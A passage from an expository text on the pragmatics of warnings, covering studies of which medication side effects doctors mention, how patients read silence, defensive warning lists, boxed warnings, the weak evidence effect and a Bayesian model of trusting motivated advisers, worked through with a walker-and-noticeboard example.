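Doctors who mention side effects do not simply pick the worst ones. Tarn, Wenger and colleagues (2014), in *Do physicians communicate the adverse effects of medications*, asked 100 primary care doctors which side effects they routinely discuss when prescribing an ACE inhibitor, a common drug for high blood pressure. They also showed 178 people, most of them elderly, a list of 28 side effects and asked which three they would most want to hear about.

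The doctors named 2.6 side effects on average. A cough was named by 89 percent of the doctors but chosen by only 4.4 percent of the patients. The patients were more interested in kidney failure (37 percent) and chest pain (31 percent), which the doctors rarely or never named.

The drug can cause life-threatening swelling, but a patient who assumes that doctors mention the worst hazard would conclude from a warning about a cough that the drug can do nothing worse. The doctors' choice makes more sense if they consider what the warning will change. Someone who isn't expecting a cough may put up with it for months or worry that it is a sign of disease. A warning about kidney failure helps less if the patient can't feel the early damage and the doctor will order blood tests anyway. Tarn and colleagues suggest that doctors choose to mention side effects that matter for managing the drug, such as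 a rash that should make the patient stop taking it.

However, the 100 doctors named 49 different combinations of side effects for the same kind of drug. Some of this variation must come from habit, so a patient should be cautious about drawing conclusions from one doctor's selection. The doctors were also describing their own behaviour, and recordings of real visits suggest that they may have described it too favourably.

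The patients valued these warnings more than a hurried doctor might expect. Tarn and colleagues asked them to imagine that they also wanted to discuss knee pain and a three-week cough. Of the 154 who wanted to hear about side effects, 104 would spend less time on their symptoms to hear about up to three side effects, and 67 of these would give up discussing their symptoms entirely to hear about more than three. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that the doctor's time was more limited than the patients' attention.

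### Patients who take silence as safety

Patients draw conclusions when a doctor says nothing about side effects. Ho and colleagues compared recordings of visits with what patients wrote about their new drugs immediately afterwards. When the doctor had not mentioned side effects, patients reported that the drug had none in 34 of 62 cases (55 percent). When the doctor had mentioned them, patients still reported none in 11 of 49 cases (22 percent). The difference may be partly due to how answers were counted, since Ho and colleagues treated "N/A" as a report of no side effects, and some patients may have meant that nobody had told them of any.

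This is the walker's inference from silence, but the doctors' habits don't justify it. Suppose doctors mention side effects for half of the drugs with serious ones and 40 percent of the drugs with only mild ones. A doctor's silence then lowers the odds of serious side effects by a factor of only 1.2. A patient who thought serious side effects were 50 percent likely should now think they are about 45 percent likely.

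Mentioning a side effect doesn't always help either. One doctor told a patient who was starting Motrin, a painkiller, "you've got to be careful not to affect your kidneys too much". Ho and colleagues say patients may not recognise a warning like this as being about a side effect, because the doctor never used the term "side effect".

### When the author may have listed everything

Now suppose a friend tells the walker that the noticeboard at the start of the path mentions wasps. The walker thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the council's lawyer wrote the notice and listed every hazard, however minor. Otherwise the guide wrote it, with room for one remark at most. As before, he thinks the loss from a stinging is equally likely to be 2 or 10. The lawyer would mention the wasps in either case, so

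P(wasps mentioned | loss = 10) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.89

P(wasps mentioned | loss = 2) = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.14 = 0.74

The friend's news therefore raises the walker's probability of the larger loss from 0.50 to only 0.55. If he had been sure that the guide wrote the notice, the news would have raised it to 0.82. The news also raises his probability that the lawyer wrote the notice from 0.70 to 0.86, because the lawyer was certain to mention the wasps and the guide was not.

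He can learn more by reading the notice himself. If he knows about the loose step and the cliff but finds only the wasps listed, he can rule out the lawyer, and his probability of the larger loss rises to 0.82. If he finds all three hazards listed, he can rule out the guide, and the probability returns to 0.50. A patient whose leaflet lists 300 side effects can be similarly confident that its author chose them as the lawyer would.

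A defensive author's omissions are much better evidence. Suppose the walker thinks there is an even chance of a nest and knows that being stung would mean a loss of 10. His friend tells him that the notice doesn't mention wasps. If the walker is certain that the guide wrote it, his probability of a nest falls to 0.26, since she might have used her remark on something else. If he thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the lawyer wrote it, his probability falls to 0.10.

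Readers learn little from a defensive list about how bad each hazard is, but they have good reason to think its author knew of no others. The list can't rule out undiscovered hazards, which are a bigger problem with a new drug than with an old one. When a doctor with little time mentions only a few side effects, her choice reveals something about her priorities, but the ones she omits could be almost anything. The patients who wrote that their drug had no side effects interpreted their doctor's silence as if she had given them a complete list.

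Legal duties to warn have the same mixed effect. Kimberlin and colleagues found that customers were more likely to receive advice in states with strict rules requiring pharmacists to counsel everyone with a new prescription. Irish pharmacists don't have to speak to every patient. Those whom Evrard and colleagues interviewed thought it acceptable to let other staff explain simple medicines such as antibiotics, but wanted to deal with higher-risk drugs themselves.

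Suppose one prescription in ten is for a high-risk drug, and pharmacists come to the counter for 60 percent of these and 15 percent of the rest. A patient who sees the pharmacist coming should raise his estimate of the probability that the drug is high-risk from 0.10 to 0.31. If the law makes pharmacists come out for 90 percent of both kinds, his estimate should stay at 0.10. Many more patients then get a warning, as the law intends, but they can no longer infer anything about the drug's risk from the pharmacist's arrival.

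### Order, boxes and signal words

An author who has to include every warning can still choose which to put first. Suppose the lawyer always lists the wasps, the step and the cliff, but expects most people to read only the top line. If he chooses that line by the value of each warning, with β at 2, he puts the wasps first with probability 0.72 if the loss from a stinging is 10 and 0.19 if it is 2. Seeing the wasps at the top then raises the walker's probability of the larger loss from 0.50 to 0.79. The walker learns almost as much from this as from the guide's single remark, because the top line holds only one warning even though the board has room for all three.

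The reader has to know how the author ordered the list, though. If it is alphabetical, the wasps come last however dangerous they are. If a list starts with the most common side effects, the reader can infer something about their probability from the order, but not their severity.

Regulators can also limit how many warnings are prominent. The FDA requires some drugs to carry a boxed warning, a serious warning with a border around it. According to The Hospitalist, manufacturers may not add one voluntarily, because the FDA wants to preserve its impact. To see why this helps, suppose one risk in ten is serious, and the regulator puts a box around 60 percent of the serious ones and 2 percent of the others. A box then raises the probability that a risk is serious from 0.10 to 0.77. If worried companies could instead box every serious risk and half of the others, a box would raise it only to 0.18.

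For dangers more urgent than those that get a boxed warning, the FDA can require the manufacturer to send a letter to healthcare providers. A doctor who doesn't know this might infer from a boxed warning that the danger could hardly be worse.

Signal words can also separate how bad a harm is from how likely it is. On American safety signs, "danger" marks a hazard that will cause death or serious injury if people don't avoid it. "Warning" marks one that could do so, and "caution" marks one that could cause minor or moderate injury. So "caution" and "warning" differ in severity, while "warning" and "danger" differ in probability. The guide's choice of remark can't distinguish severity from probability, because it depends only on their product. But these definitions are useful only if authors follow them, and an author who fears blame has a reason to write "danger" when "caution" would do.

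### When a weak warning is reassuring

The lawyer wants to avoid blame and doesn't mind what the walker concludes. Other speakers want the walker to reach a particular conclusion. The guide's brother, for example, runs a boat to the same village and would like him to think the path is dangerous.

Suppose the brother never lies, and the walker thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the footbridge is rotten. If it were, the brother would mention it nine times out of ten. Otherwise he would warn only about the nettles. When he mentions only nettles, the walker should lower his estimate that the bridge is rotten to about 4 percent, so a warning meant to frighten him has reassured him. Psychologists call this the weak evidence effect. It works like the faint praise in James's reference, except that the speaker needn't want to help anyone.

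*A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* describes an experiment with 723 people that tested whether the effect depends on what listeners expect of the speaker. In the Stick Contest, a judge has to decide whether the average length of five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, is above or below five inches. Two contestants can see all the sticks, and each may show the judge one. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks are long, and the other if the judge decides that they are short.

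A six-inch stick can be evidence for or against long sticks, depending on how the contestant chose it. Six inches is above the midpoint, so if she picked the stick at random, it raises the probability that the average is above five inches from 0.50 to 0.58. If she always shows her longest stick, the other four must be six inches or shorter, and the probability falls to 0.03. These figures assume that each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches, and they exclude cases where the average is exactly five.

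The researchers first asked participants which stick each contestant would show from a set of 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, then had them play the judge. Of the 723 participants, 485 expected contestants to show their strongest evidence. When these participants saw a weak stick, they moved away from the contestant's side, to an average of 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238 expected something less extreme and averaged 50.1.

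This fits the idea that people reason about why the speaker chose her evidence. In a rival account, people have a fixed standard for how strong evidence should be and count anything weaker against the speaker. That account also predicts that weak evidence will backfire, but it doesn't explain why this would happen only among people who expect speakers to show their best evidence. An RSA model that included each participant's expectations fitted the answers best, though its lead over the rival was small compared with the uncertainty in the scores.

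The researchers did not assign people to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much attention they paid. Participants also had to think about the contestants' strategy just before judging, which may have prompted reasoning they wouldn't otherwise have done. Even those who expected the strongest evidence stopped far short of 0.03, as people do when they underestimate what a seller's silence means.

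In the model, the speaker's persuasion weight determines how much of this reasoning is justified. At zero, she has no preference among her true sticks, and the listener can take what he sees at face value. As the weight grows, more sticks fall short of what he expects. A list of minor hazards from the brother should therefore be reassuring, because he would have mentioned anything worse. The same hazards on the lawyer's notice are less reassuring if the notice also lists the bridge a few lines further down.

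### Inferring motives and facts together

The brother might also lie. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, model a listener who allows for this. Their speaker knows what each of the listener's possible actions a is worth to the listener and to herself, and cares about a mixture of the two:

R_joint(a) = κ · R_listener(a) + (1 − κ) · R_speaker(a)

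(They write λ for κ, which is 1 for a pure altruist and 0 for someone purely selfish.) She chooses what to say by softmax, according to how much R_joint she expects from the listener's response. The listener may be unsure of her rewards and of κ, so he considers every combination, weights each by how well it explains what she said, and adds up the results:

P(R_listener | u) ∝ Σ P(u | R_speaker, R_listener, κ) · P(R_speaker) · P(R_listener) · P(κ)

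In simulations, the speaker says that an action is worth 1 to the listener. A listener who is sure the speaker is selfish learns nothing from this. He believes her if he thinks she is altruistic or if she gains nothing from the action. Between these extremes, his trust falls as her possible gain rises.

The walker therefore has to judge the brother and the bridge at the same time. Suppose the brother says that the bridge is rotten. The walker thinks he is equally likely to be honest or selfish, and that a selfish boatman would say this whatever the state of the bridge. The claim raises the walker's probability that the bridge is rotten from 0.30 to 0.46, and his probability that the brother is selfish from 0.50 to 0.77. If the walker later finds that the bridge is sound, he will know that the brother is selfish.

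Oktar and colleagues tested the model on 77 people, who imagined that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card. Participants rated the card, then rated it again assuming that the recommender would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. As the model predicts, they trusted the recommendation more when they considered the recommender altruistic, and less when the recommender stood to gain. When the recommender was a stranger, some ratings fell below the neutral point, so participants apparently suspected that the card was worse than others. The simulations could not produce this result because they included no actions that were bad for the listener.

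Each participant rated the same card at all four bonuses, which gave them a strong hint about what the researchers were looking for. In real life, people may never learn that a recommendation comes with a bonus, or may not think to ask.

A stranger who earns a referral bonus for a credit card has a reason to praise it, so listeners discount the praise. By the same reasoning, drug companies' warnings should be unusually believable, because the companies lose sales when warnings put patients off. But a company that expects to pay more in a lawsuit over an omitted warning than it would lose in sales also has a reason to warn, and a patient who knows this should discount its warning about a remote side effect.

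More recent work suggests that people are good at this kind of discounting but can still be fooled. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites a later study by Oktar and colleagues, in which an ideal Bayesian listener based on RSA best described how people respond to advice from someone with a motive. It also cites work by Fang and colleagues (2026), who found that listeners don't guard against speakers who anticipate and exploit their inferences. The brother could take advantage of this by first admitting that the nettles are nothing to worry about. The walker might take that as a sign of honesty and then believe him about the bridge.
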